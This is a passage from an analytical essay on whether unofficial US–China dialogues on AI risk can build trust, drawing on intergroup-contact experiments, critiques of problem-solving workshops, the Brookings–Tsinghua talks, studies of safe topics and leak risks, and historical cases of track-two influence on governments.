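Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, included only the 27 studies they found that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, almost as large as before, but it was largest in the least precise studies. That pattern would appear if small studies with disappointing results tended to stay unpublished. Lowe notes that extending the pattern to a perfectly precise study gives a predicted effect of roughly zero. Only three of the 27 studies had analysis plans published in advance, and their average effect was 0.016.

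Lowe then looked for experiments registered before their results were analysed, and counted only the primary outcomes named in advance. He obtained results for 34 experiments, with 35,391 participants in 20 countries. Where contact was the only difference between the groups compared, the average effect was about 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations, and the 95% confidence intervals included zero. An effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Results varied from place to place, and Lowe's model predicts that about a quarter of future programmes would make relations slightly worse.

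More time together does not seem to solve the problem. Norwegian recruits who shared rooms with soldiers from ethnic minorities during an eight-week boot camp thought better of immigrants' work ethic afterwards, but were no more likely to think immigrants made Norway a better place to live. A vocational course in Afghanistan that put locals together with migrants for over 300 hours had no effect on how the locals thought of migrants or behaved towards them.

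Some much shorter conversations worked better. Lowe describes an experiment in Florida in which door-to-door canvassers asked people to consider the perspective of transgender people. Tolerance rose by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations and stayed higher for at least three months, whether or not the canvasser was transgender. Later experiments found effects about half as large, and no effect from conversations that consisted only of arguments. These results are encouraging for Kelman's method, which depends on getting people to explain and understand each other's concerns, but less so for a dialogue in which each delegation presents slides and defends a position.

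### Inside the team and outside it

Salma Mousa's *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020) reports the experiment that bears most directly on whether trust spreads beyond the people who have met. Mousa organised football leagues in two cities in northern Iraq for Christians displaced by the Islamic State, many of whom believed that their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. She randomly assigned each team either three Muslim players or additional Christian players. The season lasted two months, and between 183 and 459 Christian players provided data, depending on the outcome measured.

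Christians with Muslim teammates were friendlier than other Christians towards Muslims they met through football. They were 26 percentage points more likely to vote to give a sportsmanship prize to a Muslim from another team, and 13 points more likely to accept a place in a mixed team the next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. Some teams had recruited new Muslim players themselves.

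Mousa also tested how the players treated Muslims they did not know. She gave everyone a voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, invited them to a mixed dinner and let them choose whether a small donation went to a church or a neutral charity. She did not detect a difference between players with Muslim teammates and those without on any of these tests. Players with Muslim teammates were also no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours, and they blamed Muslim civilians no less for what Christians had suffered. They did agree more strongly with the more abstract claim that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

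Driving 40 minutes to Mosul takes more effort, money and nerve than voting for someone you know, which may explain part of the gap. But Lowe finds a similar pattern across his experiments. The average effect was 0.16 standard deviations on outcomes that included the people participants had met, and 0.03 on outcomes about the other group as a whole. The first figure is uncertain because it rests on only six experiments. Still, contact seems able to create lasting relationships, but much less able to change what people think of the rest of the other group.

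Although this result is narrower, the Princeton psychologists Elizabeth Levy Paluck and Chelsey Clark called Mousa's study the first known test of Allport's idea to show that contact can change real-world behaviour, according to Science News' *Interfaith soccer teams eased Muslim-Christian tensions*.

### Being heard

In most workshops both sides do the same things. In *The power of being heard*, Bruneau and Saxe (2012) asked whether the same exercise suits both the stronger and the weaker party. They randomly assigned 47 white Americans and 76 Mexican immigrants in Phoenix, Arizona, to one of two roles. Senders wrote about the hardest problems facing their own group. Responders read such an account from a member of the other group and summarised it in their own words, without comment. The partner, whom participants saw over a silent video link, was the researchers' assistant.

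White Americans' view of Mexican immigrants improved by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale after summarising, and by 2.9 points after writing about their own problems. The immigrants' view of white Americans fell by 4.2 points when they had to summarise and rose by 1.5 points when they wrote and were heard, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. In this experiment, then, the difference between the two exercises for the immigrants came mostly from the harm done by summarising rather than from any benefit of being heard.

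Bruneau and Saxe found stronger evidence for the effect of being heard in a second experiment, with 65 Palestinians in Ramallah and 59 Israelis in Tel Aviv. They added a control group whose members read an account by someone from the other side and wrote one of their own, but got no reply. Palestinians who wrote to an Israeli and got back a summary came to think better of Israelis. Palestinians in the control group did not, so it apparently mattered that an Israeli had listened. Israelis' views of Palestinians improved more from listening than from speaking.

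Bruneau and Saxe suggest that people in a weaker group already spend much of their time considering the stronger group's point of view but lack an audience. Saxe told MIT News that where people see being disregarded as the main obstacle to progress, being heard can partly address it. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments were small, with only about 20 people in each condition in the Middle East. Each exchange lasted no more than half an hour, and the assistants had trained to summarise politely, whereas a real counterpart may listen less well.

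### Rouhana's objections

Rouhana, writing before most of these experiments, complained mainly that the evidence was anecdotal. He also thought organisers were bound to overestimate their results, because their reputations and funding depend on the work and because a workshop may be their main experience of the conflict, whereas participants live in it. So when a dozen people come to trust each other, the organisers may report that trust has grown between two nations. Participants can exaggerate too, to justify their effort.

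Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat who ran long unofficial dialogues, answered that how ideas come to influence events may be a question more for historians than for social scientists. There are also practical difficulties. A control group would require organisers to turn away influential people at random, questionnaires would irritate those who were admitted, and publishing the results might break confidentiality. Rouhana concedes most of this but does not accept it as an excuse. Researchers could interview participants over several years, or compare what they write and say in public before and after a workshop. The comparison would be easy for the AI dialogues, whose members publish a great deal.

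He also points out that many participants had stopped demonising the enemy long before they came, so any tolerance they show afterwards may not have come from the workshop. Kelman chose people for their ability to spread ideas, so he could reply that he never set out to convert the hostile. This is a good reason to hold workshops for moderates, but it weakens the claim that workshops change minds. Mousa's study is less open to the objection, because she recruited 42 of roughly 45 teams in the area.

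Rouhana is as concerned about unequal power as about self-selection. Organisers treat both sides as equals and give their needs the same weight. The resulting ideas may be fair, but the stronger party usually has no reason to accept them. Rouhana answers that somebody may later take up a proposal that everyone had dismissed, if the balance of power shifts or both sides tire of a stalemate. The political scientist Alexander George described such ideas to him as a capital investment, and Rouhana adds that the return could be nil.

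The objection I would expect organisers to find most uncomfortable comes from his own experience.

Members of the continuing workshop were capable, motivated and used to each other. Yet at each meeting Rouhana saw signs that they could not always apply earlier lessons to new events, particularly when relations outside the workshop were bad. He calls this "unlearning". Between meetings, participants had heard every incident explained from only one side. They also had reason to keep quiet about what they had learned, because showing understanding for an adversary risks accusations of disloyalty. Those who did speak might qualify their insights until little remained of them.

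### From footballers to scientists

None of these experiments involved senior scientists from rival states. *Intergroup contact*, an article on a Tufts University website, notes that most published studies of contact concern children and students. The Israelis and Palestinians in Bruneau and Saxe's experiment were 24 on average. People in their fifties with established views and reputations to protect may change less.

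The experiments also measure how people feel about members of the other group, which matters less for AI. A displaced Iraqi Christian may have to overcome fear and hatred before he can play football with a Muslim. A Chinese computer scientist and an American one have probably read each other's papers, and personal hostility seldom keeps them apart. Their doubts are about what the other country's government intends and what its laboratories are doing. A dialogue could therefore be useful without making the participants friendlier, and participants who did become friendlier could still have the same doubts.

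The contrast between trust in known people and trust in strangers probably carries over to the AI dialogues, because it appears in very different settings. Organisers can reasonably hope that participants will keep working together and answer each other's calls in a crisis, but they have much less reason to hope that this trust will extend to people who did not attend. Unlearning should carry over as well, because participants return to employers and colleagues who discuss the other country mostly with each other.

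The findings on power are harder to apply because China and the United States are far more evenly matched than Palestinians and Israelis, and which of them is weaker depends on the subject. Chinese participants might feel like the weaker party when discussing American controls on advanced chips, and might gain more from being listened to carefully than from hearing American concerns explained again, but this is a guess. An experiment in Mexico that Lowe describes gives some support to treating both sides as equals. Supporters of opposing parties answered questions together for ten minutes and treated each other better afterwards, but the improvement lasted only when both partners' answers had counted equally.

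What participants do together may matter more than how long they talk. In Lowe's own experiment with Indian cricketers, contact between teammates of different castes had strong positive effects, while contact between opponents had negative effects that he could measure only imprecisely. In a West Bengal factory, working with Muslims improved Hindus' attitudes toward them only when the task required continuous coordination, although mixed teams were less productive on those tasks. Chinese and American researchers compete to build better models, but they could work together on how to test them. If the factory result holds for them, writing a test together should do more for their relationship than presenting papers in turn, even if the work goes more slowly.

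Joint technical work would also suit the search for new options, the part of Kelman's method that researchers have tested least. Engineers in both countries can try out a proposed safety test on their own models and see whether it works, whereas Israelis and Palestinians could not try out a border in advance.

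## Conditions for trust in the AI dialogues

Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and national security since October 2019, making theirs the longest-running AI dialogue. Much of their joint work has been on definitions instead of tests. Few workshops have given the same people so many chances to get to know each other, so the dialogue is useful for studying the conditions under which trust grows. However, it is a single case that can't be repeated in another city or with other people.

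### Seven years of talks

In Brookings' public webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, described its origins. Around 2018, AI was improving fast, people in Washington and Beijing were talking about an arms race, and the two governments had little contact on the subject. Meserole and his colleagues worried that each country would arm itself against what it imagined the other was building. They wanted only two countries to take part because they believed constructive norms on nuclear weapons had begun between the superpowers and spread from there.

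Xiao Qian of CISS gave the Chinese account at the same event. Tsinghua's World Peace Forum held a session on AI governance in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying about a dialogue, and the first round took place in October. Xiao's team hoped for a channel of communication, better understanding and trust. The experts went on to discuss fairly specific military problems, such as how a system identifies targets, what data its developers train it on, and whether using it complies with international law.

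According to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (Hass and Kahl, 2024), the American and Chinese teams met quietly in neutral countries to learn how each side decides to use AI in national-security systems and whether both could accept some common limits. The dialogue moved online during the pandemic and continued through Beijing's suspension of military talks in 2022 and two changes of American president. In the dialogue's seven years, the two governments held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in 2024.

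Both teams soon found that they lacked agreed meanings for basic terms. When Dong Ting of CISS joined the terminology group in September 2023, she found that everyone wanted to manage the risks of AI but could not say exactly which risks they meant. Some were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse. The results came out in August 2024. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, speaks of a single shared glossary, but Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes two parallel ones, one by each country's experts. CISS published the Chinese team's glossary as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), which opens by defining "weapon".

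The work continued at the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the sides exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and then each defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to its glossary in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes Dong as saying that the work was partly about "understanding why we define things differently". If so, the organisers could easily measure that understanding by asking each team to guess the other's definition before seeing it, and checking whether the guesses improve from one round to the next.

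Members of both delegations have also published on military AI, including Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. By 2026 the subject had widened to what terrorists and other non-state actors might do with AI. Edelman raised this worry for Brookings, and the Chinese team took it up in a volume of essays that June. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, warn that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities once confined to state laboratories. Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. The trust game predicts cooperation on this kind of danger at low levels of trust.

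Xiao judged in January 2025 that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and limited. This fits the contact experiments, in which trust rarely spread beyond the people who had met. But Xiao helps run the dialogue, and Rouhana's warning about organisers who judge their own work applies to her as much as to Kelman. The dialogue's survival does not prove trust either, because both institutions gain standing from it and donors have been willing to pay for it.

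### What the 2023 guide rests on

Guest and colleagues' October 2023 guide is for organisers of meetings about catastrophes that AI systems could cause by pursuing goals their developers never intended. The participants are mostly technical people, and none are officials. Hardly anyone had studied such meetings, so Guest and colleagues drew on three other kinds of knowledge.

They first looked for precedents and chose three. The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms. At Asilomar in 1975, biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The third was a series of workshops on AI ethics for participants from East and West. None is a close match. Pugwash involved few Chinese scientists, the AI workshops did not centre on catastrophes,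 and only five of the 139 people at Asilomar came from Soviet institutions.

Guest and colleagues also used two handbooks by experienced practitioners, Burgess and Burgess (2010) and Jones (2015), which mostly concern violent conflicts within countries. They also relied on their own judgement as AI governance specialists, though they admit to limited experience of safety dialogues. They acknowledge all these weaknesses and tell organisers to depart from the advice where its reasons do not apply. The guide is best read as a careful record of what sensible people believed in 2023. Nobody has run AI dialogues with and without a given condition and compared the results. For two of the conditions, repeated meetings and joint technical tasks, there are comparisons from other settings, such as barracks, sports teams and a factory. The others rest on practitioners' judgement and a few historical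 episodes.

### Inside the meeting

Guest and colleagues saw advantages both in inviting the same participants again and in replacing them. If the same ten people from each side attended all 14 rounds, they would form 100 cross-national pairs, each with 14 chances to meet. Entirely new teams every round would form 1,400 pairs, each meeting once. Working trust probably requires the same people to return, because participants need time to see whether a counterpart keeps confidences and whether his account of his own country holds up.

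The contact experiments give this some support, but they give no reason to think that more meetings will change opinions of the other country. A fixed team, however, can lack the expertise it needs when the subject changes. Specialists in autonomous weapons, for example, may know little about pathogens. Brookings and Tsinghua seem to have compromised by keeping a stable core and bringing in newcomers such as Dong through a working group.

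**Confidentiality.** Under the Chatham House rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend it because people speak more freely, and because a good proposal can become controversial once outsiders know who made it. The Pugwash organisers considered confidentiality essential, but they never tried doing without it. However, Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate, because a closed meeting would have looked like a secretive group of scientists deciding for everyone else. But most participants at Asilomar came from the United States or its allies and had less to fear from being quoted in a newspaper than a Chinese professor has.

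Guest and colleagues do not think organisers can or should hide participants' identities from governments, and a Chinese participant may worry more about his own ministry than about the press. This may help explain why people still read out prepared statements in closed rooms. Their guide leaves open whether to tell the public who attended. Anonymity protects participants from attack at home but denies them credit for working on safety. Organisers could name only the participants who benefit from publicity.

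Guest and colleagues want participants to understand early how little power some of the others have. Otherwise, an American researcher might assume that a Tsinghua professor can change the Chinese government's position, while the professor assumes that the American can delay his company's next model. If the government or the company then does the opposite of what they argued for, each may conclude that the other was lying. Guest and colleagues cite no study for this, but an anecdote from Jones's handbook supports it. Jones once worked with two groups that each thought its own politics messy and the other side's orderly, so each waited for the other to act first. The deadlock broke when he pointed out that they held the same belief about each other.

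The advice conflicts with another of the guide's recommendations, to invite people with good connections. If a participant admits that he has no influence at home, the others may wonder why they should spend three days with him. Edelman's answer, as he told Hass, is that a track two dialogue can never claim more access than official talks but can hope to contribute better ideas.

Jones recommends a venue that is comfortable, easy to reach and suited to shared meals and excursions, and that gives neither side symbolic control. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has followed this principle loosely. Munich is in a country allied with the United States, but it may have been chosen because the round could take place alongside the Munich Security Conference. Meeting in a third country costs more and makes it harder for an official or a laboratory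 director to drop in for an hour.

Two American accounts of the official Geneva talks suggest that preparation matters more than meeting in a neutral city, though both describe a single meeting. Hass calls the talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. They say the discussion drifted to politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

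**Language.** Many Chinese AI researchers speak good English. Inviting only them is easier for organisers but may exclude some of the best people. Interpreters slow a conversation down, and they need to know machine learning as well as both languages. Guest and colleagues also recommend glossaries, citing a shared one that seems to have helped Americans and Chinese discuss nuclear security. The Brookings–Tsinghua terminology group was already at work when they wrote, but its first glossaries did not appear until almost five years after the first round.

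**Third countries.** The guide leans towards inviting participants from other countries because a wider group brings in more expertise, looks more legitimate to outsiders and is less likely to treat everything as a contest between two rivals. A Chinese scientist may also find it easier to explain a trip to a multinational meeting than one to a meeting with Americans. But larger groups agree less easily, and most of the obvious guests come from countries allied with the United States. Of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, all but China, India and the United States itself are clear American allies. Chinese participants could easily feel outnumbered eight to one, even at a meeting meant to look balanced.

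Meserole and his colleagues chose a bilateral format, and their dialogue has lasted the longest. IDAIS chose a multinational format and has produced several joint statements. Both formats have evidently worked well enough to continue, but the dialogues differ in too many other ways to tell which format builds more trust.

**Technical agendas.** Technical questions more often have right answers, which people can look for together without defending a national position. Berg thought the biologists at Asilomar became more engaged when they discussed practical safeguards, such as organisms that could not survive outside a laboratory. This condition has better comparative evidence than most, because the results of experiments with Indian cricketers and Bengal factory workers support shared tasks. But those tasks were physical, and a seminar on alignment research may not have the same effect.

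Guest and colleagues also advise against spending much time on military uses of AI, because people tend to think about national security in zero-sum terms. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has been about national security from the start. Its purpose and participants are different, so it does not refute the advice, but it shows that a dialogue can survive a military agenda. Former officials may even find it easier to stay interested in a subject their old ministries care about. In 2026, Sun took a middle position. He wanted the countries to build on principles they had already accepted in military matters, above all human control of nuclear weapons, and to look for more practical cooperation elsewhere.

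### Which subjects are safe to discuss

An organiser who wants a technical agenda still has to find subjects that matter to both sides. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such subjects in 30 Chinese and 14 American official and corporate documents collected in April 2024. They read each document in its original language, sorted 430 passages by type of risk or policy, and judged how far the two countries' documents agreed.

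A comparison of documents from both countries found strong agreement that AI systems should be reliable and that users should know how the systems work. Both sets of documents also favoured using AI to make AI safer and consulting outside experts and companies. Agreement was moderate on bias, cybersecurity, dangerous capabilities and several other matters, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

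The moderate cases are more interesting than the strong ones because they show how two people can mean different things by the same word. President Biden's 2023 executive order judged chemical weapons risk by how much an AI system would help someone beyond what they could find on the internet. The Chinese think tank CAICT also tested for hazardous chemicals, but classed them as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. An American who hears that Chinese developers test for chemical risks might therefore imagine a different test from the one they run. They may feel deceived if they later learn the details, even though nobody lied.

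These findings have limitations. Siddiqui and colleagues did not measure how consistently different readers would sort the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Agreement between documents is also weak evidence of where a conversation would be useful. Two sides that both want reliable products can discuss reliability pleasantly and learn almost nothing about each other's intentions. Since 2024 the overlap may have shifted towards more serious dangers, judging by how often Xiao and Edelman both mention biology and hacking.

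However, governments worry about leaks when researchers discuss serious dangers. In *Topics for Track IIs*, IAPS separates the risk that participants spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems from the risk that they reveal how powerful their own country's systems already are. IAPS notes that a participant might deliberately reveal their country's capabilities, thinking it will build trust. That could work, since handing over a secret would count as a costly signal in the trust game. Organisers should surely keep such secrets off the agenda, but this also rules out some of the most convincing reassurance.

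It is unclear whether revealing capabilities would make a race worse. More disclosure increases the danger in one formal model that IAPS cites, but in a later model it does so only when a small lead greatly affects who wins.

The most systematic treatment of leaks comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They assess whether each kind of joint research could advance AI everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose other national secrets or give a hostile partner the chance to do damage. They expect the least trouble from verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, and from shared protocols, such as a common format for reporting accidents.

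| Possible harm | Research on verification | Shared protocols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advances AI everywhere | Unlikely when the method only checks a known claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. Some methods could reveal new properties of a model | Unlikely, since protocols mostly write down existing practice |
| Helps the rival in particular | Unlikely if both sides already know the facts they are checking | Minimal where both sides share the knowledge |
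| Exposes other secrets | Possible, because inspectors in a data centre may see its hardware and security systems | Unlikely, unless the protocol goes into national-security details |
| Lets a partner do damage | Possible, through a hidden flaw that lets a country fake compliance | No direct access to AI systems, but states may push for standards that favour their own firms |

Some of these risks have remedies. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Developers could publish a verification tool's code and pay outsiders to find flaws. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock against unauthorised nuclear detonation, because the design was simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

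Bucknall and colleagues think it is harder to cooperate on shared research infrastructure and joint evaluations. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires knowledge that no government wants to share. This complicates the idea that Chinese and American researchers should build trust by writing safety tests together. They could still write tests together for less sensitive abilities, or agree on how to run and report a test while each country keeps the dangerous questions secret.

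The analysis consists of reasoning and historical analogies, and nobody has counted actual leaks from joint projects. Two of its authors, including Siddiqui, also work for the Safe AI Forum, the organisation behind IDAIS, and so have an interest in finding subjects that are safe to discuss. But there is a good argument that critics exaggerate the danger from dialogues in particular. Guest and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to give away an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference. China has also been the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, so a few days of talks add little to the existing exchange.

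For the remaining cases, Matt Sheehan (2026) proposes a rule of thumb in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*: if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, and a method that looks harmless today may prove useful for something else. Still, the rule is better than banning anything that might help the other side at all, because some valuable safety techniques also make a model more useful.

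Sheehan also thinks the two governments don't need to trust each other at this stage. He wants each side to gain confidence in how well the other understands the technology and its risks. Experts can give each other this confidence. If a Chinese engineer claims to test for a certain danger, an American who has built similar tests can ask what went wrong the first time, and an engineer who has never run one will struggle to answer. Unlike a prepared statement, such an exchange shows whether the other side could act safely, though not whether it will.

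### Limits the organisers cannot remove

The dialogues also depend on laws and policies that conveners cannot change. Since 2017 China has required foreign non-profit organisations to register with the police and find an approved Chinese sponsor, or to run temporary activities through a Chinese partner. This makes a host such as Tsinghua almost indispensable for a meeting in China and lets the authorities easily stop one. In 2023 China also widened its counter-espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security and interests, without clearly defining either term. Chinese scientists may not know in advance whether the law covers an unpublished test result. The Chatham House rule would not protect them, because it is only a promise among participants.

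Travel is another difficulty. Journalists reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. The United States can also refuse them visas. In the past, visa trouble sometimes kept scientists away from Pugwash meetings, as Guest and colleagues note. Meeting in a third country avoids the need for American visas and may get around advice that names only the United States, but it doesn't help when an employer prefers its staff not to travel abroad.

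On the American side, the main obstacle is export controls, which restrict what technology American companies and researchers may supply to China. Academics may have to check their partners against sanctions lists and their research against a list of controlled technologies. In 2026 the US government extended the controls to AI models. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that on 12 June it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic's chief executive had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, which can find previously unknown flaws in software. Chinese participants can therefore discuss the risks of such a model but cannot examine it, so they have to accept American claims about it largely without verification.

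Accusations over distillation have made technical contact even more delicate. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which can cheaply copy some of that model's abilities. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. To a company watching its servers, a large safety evaluation by outsiders can look similar, because both involve sending a model thousands of questions and keeping the answers. A Chinese laboratory that offers to test an American model for safety has to overcome that suspicion. Its researchers may also have to answer for something their employer did without asking them, the situation Guest and colleagues feared.

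MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the official talks, and Sheehan rejects any bargain in which China promises more safety in return for chips. Their reasons are sound for governments, which might otherwise treat safety as a concession to trade. But Xiao's essay shows that at least one central Chinese participant sees the controls as evidence of what Washington wants, and she will presumably keep thinking so whether or not they are on the agenda. Unofficial experts can discuss the controls without starting a negotiation, because they have no power to offer or withhold chips.

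## How the results of a dialogue reach governments

The scientists and former officials in a dialogue affect policy only if someone with authority takes up what they say, because they cannot issue export licences, sign agreements or order a laboratory to stop a training run themselves. Conflict researchers use the term "transfer" for the passage of ideas, information or relationships from a dialogue to governments and the public. Participants often claim that transfer has happened, but outsiders have trouble checking because the meetings are private and officials rarely explain where they got an idea.

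### Five routes

A participant can later take office and bring what he has learned. In late 1960 the engineer Jerome Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow went to Moscow for one of the Pugwash conferences, and by the end of January both were working in President Kennedy's White House, Wiesner as science adviser. Organisers can hardly plan for this, since they would have to guess who will win an election. The best-known people on the American side of the AI dialogues have moved the other way, out of government. Sarah Beran, formerly of the National Security Council, was preparing in September 2026 to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, according to KPBS. Former officials like her know how agencies make decisions and whom to call, but that knowledge goes out of date.

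Briefings are more routine, and they often convey information about the other side rather than an agreed proposal. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told NPR that unofficial talks give policymakers "a sort of road map" of how each side sees an issue and might react. A dialogue that ends in disagreement can still produce a useful briefing.

Sometimes participants meet the other side's leaders directly. In November 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, received the American delegates to a dialogue between the two countries' political parties and called for more cooperation on AI, as VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports. The coverage describes what Wang told the Americans but does not show whether he learned anything from them.

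Published ideas can reach officials whom no participant in the dialogue knows. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested topics for the official AI talks after speaking to central participants in track two dialogue, people involved in the Chinese negotiations and a California state senator, among others. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces the article. It is hard to tell which of the people interviewed supplied such ideas, though easy to establish when the ideas appeared.

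In the fifth route, a government official asks a participant to mention a possible arrangement. If the other side reacts badly, the government can deny that it proposed anything. This is easy and often sensible, but it can harm the dialogue. A participant who learns that his counterpart's personal opinion was in fact a government's way of testing his reaction may wonder whether the other opinions he has heard were sincere.

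### The autonomy dilemma

Most of these routes work better when participants are close to their governments, but that closeness tends to make them guarded. Herman Kraft named this problem in *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track Two Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (2000), which discusses policy institutes that advised Southeast Asian governments and a wider council of security experts from around the Pacific. These groups' official connections got them heard but made it harder to criticise policy or raise subjects that governments preferred to avoid.

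In the same AI dialogue, the Chinese delegation may be too close to its government to speak freely, while the American delegation may have too little access to an uninterested administration to be heard.

Some official involvement may, however, make people more candid. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) that experts need places to disagree openly without fearing political or regulatory trouble, or difficulty with future travel. Only governments can give them that assurance. At a panel in October 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings made a related point about the official talks, saying that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China" (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily 2026). A Chinese scientist who knows that the leadership approves of talking to Americans about AI accidents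 probably risks less by doing so.

So the damage probably comes less from official approval than from officials attending or deciding what participants will say. Governments could ask experts questions before a meeting and hear from them afterwards without sending anyone. Kimmel wants governments to go further and invite public comments on what the official AI talks should cover, as the US government did in 2026 for a proposed US–China trade board. Written comments would help with what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap": companies, universities and safety groups know most about the newest models, while governments have the power to act. They would not help much with Chinese experts' reluctance to criticise their own ministries, because the criticism would be in writing.

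### Research on earlier conflicts

Esra Çuhadar's *Assessing Transfer from Track Two Diplomacy* (2009) compares unofficial Israeli–Palestinian meetings on water and on the status of Jerusalem, two issues that a final peace agreement would have to settle. She separates the meetings' effects on the process of official negotiations from their effects on the outcome. Organisers of AI dialogues would do well to make the same distinction, because a dialogue can prepare future negotiators and introduce them to each other even if none of its proposals ends up in an agreement.

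Comparing talks on two subjects within one conflict is also a good design. The governments and the general state of relations are much the same in both cases, so a difference in transfer is more likely to come from the subject, the participants or how organisers passed on the results. Researchers could similarly compare unofficial US–China talks on pathogens with those on military AI.

Tobias Böhmelt's statistical study *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (2010) compared mediation by official bodies, by unofficial ones and by both together. It found that combined efforts were on the whole more effective than separate ones, which supports the usual view that track two should supplement official diplomacy. But mediators were not assigned to conflicts at random. Official and unofficial mediators may find it easiest to work together where the parties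 already want a settlement, which would make the combination look more effective than it is. The AI dialogues also differ from these cases because they usually have no mediator and are not trying to end a war.

Historians of nuclear arms control have been able to trace particular ideas and people. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traces the modern idea of arms control to a group of American strategists and scientists in the late 1950s and early 1960s. They argued that two enemies that kept threatening each other could still agree on limits that made nuclear war less likely. Some of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration. The idea then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between scientists, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

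According to Adler, the dialogues spread an idea that one country's experts had already worked out at home. This is real influence, but it differs from the joint discovery of new options that Kelman hoped for.

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) focuses more on how Soviet scientists and their Western contacts influenced Moscow. In the centralised Soviet system, few people could reach the leadership, but anyone who persuaded the leader could change policy quickly. American scientists could get a hearing much more easily but then had to overcome opponents in Congress, the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories. Mikhail Gorbachev listened to several scientists who had long discussed arms control with Americans, so arguments that were years old quickly began to affect policy.

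If China works in a similar way, a dialogue that seems useless for years could have a large effect once a leader becomes interested, but it could also actually be useless. Organisers who cite the Soviet case as a reason for patience should be able to name the ideas they are keeping ready and the people who would present them.

### How to judge a claim of influence

A person who claims that a dialogue influenced a government should be able to answer four questions:

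- Did the idea appear in the dialogue before it appeared in that government's own policy?
- Who carried it from one to the other?
- Have officials confirmed that they used it?
- Could the government have got it from somewhere else?

A claim can fail this test and still be true, since good messengers are discreet. But then outsiders have little reason to believe it.

One Cold War episode comes close to being a clear case of unofficial dialogue influencing a government. In May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed to let American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, and by July the seismologists were recording there. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, did the most to take the idea to the Soviet government. It is hard to dispute that the government consented,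 because foreigners with seismometers could not otherwise have worked so close to a secret military site. The scientists can take credit for the arrangement, but the idea of detecting nuclear tests with seismometers dates from the 1950s.

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who takes part in the military AI dialogue, told NPR that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". According to the report carried by KPBS, he also said, less strongly, that informal discussions helped prepare the agreement.

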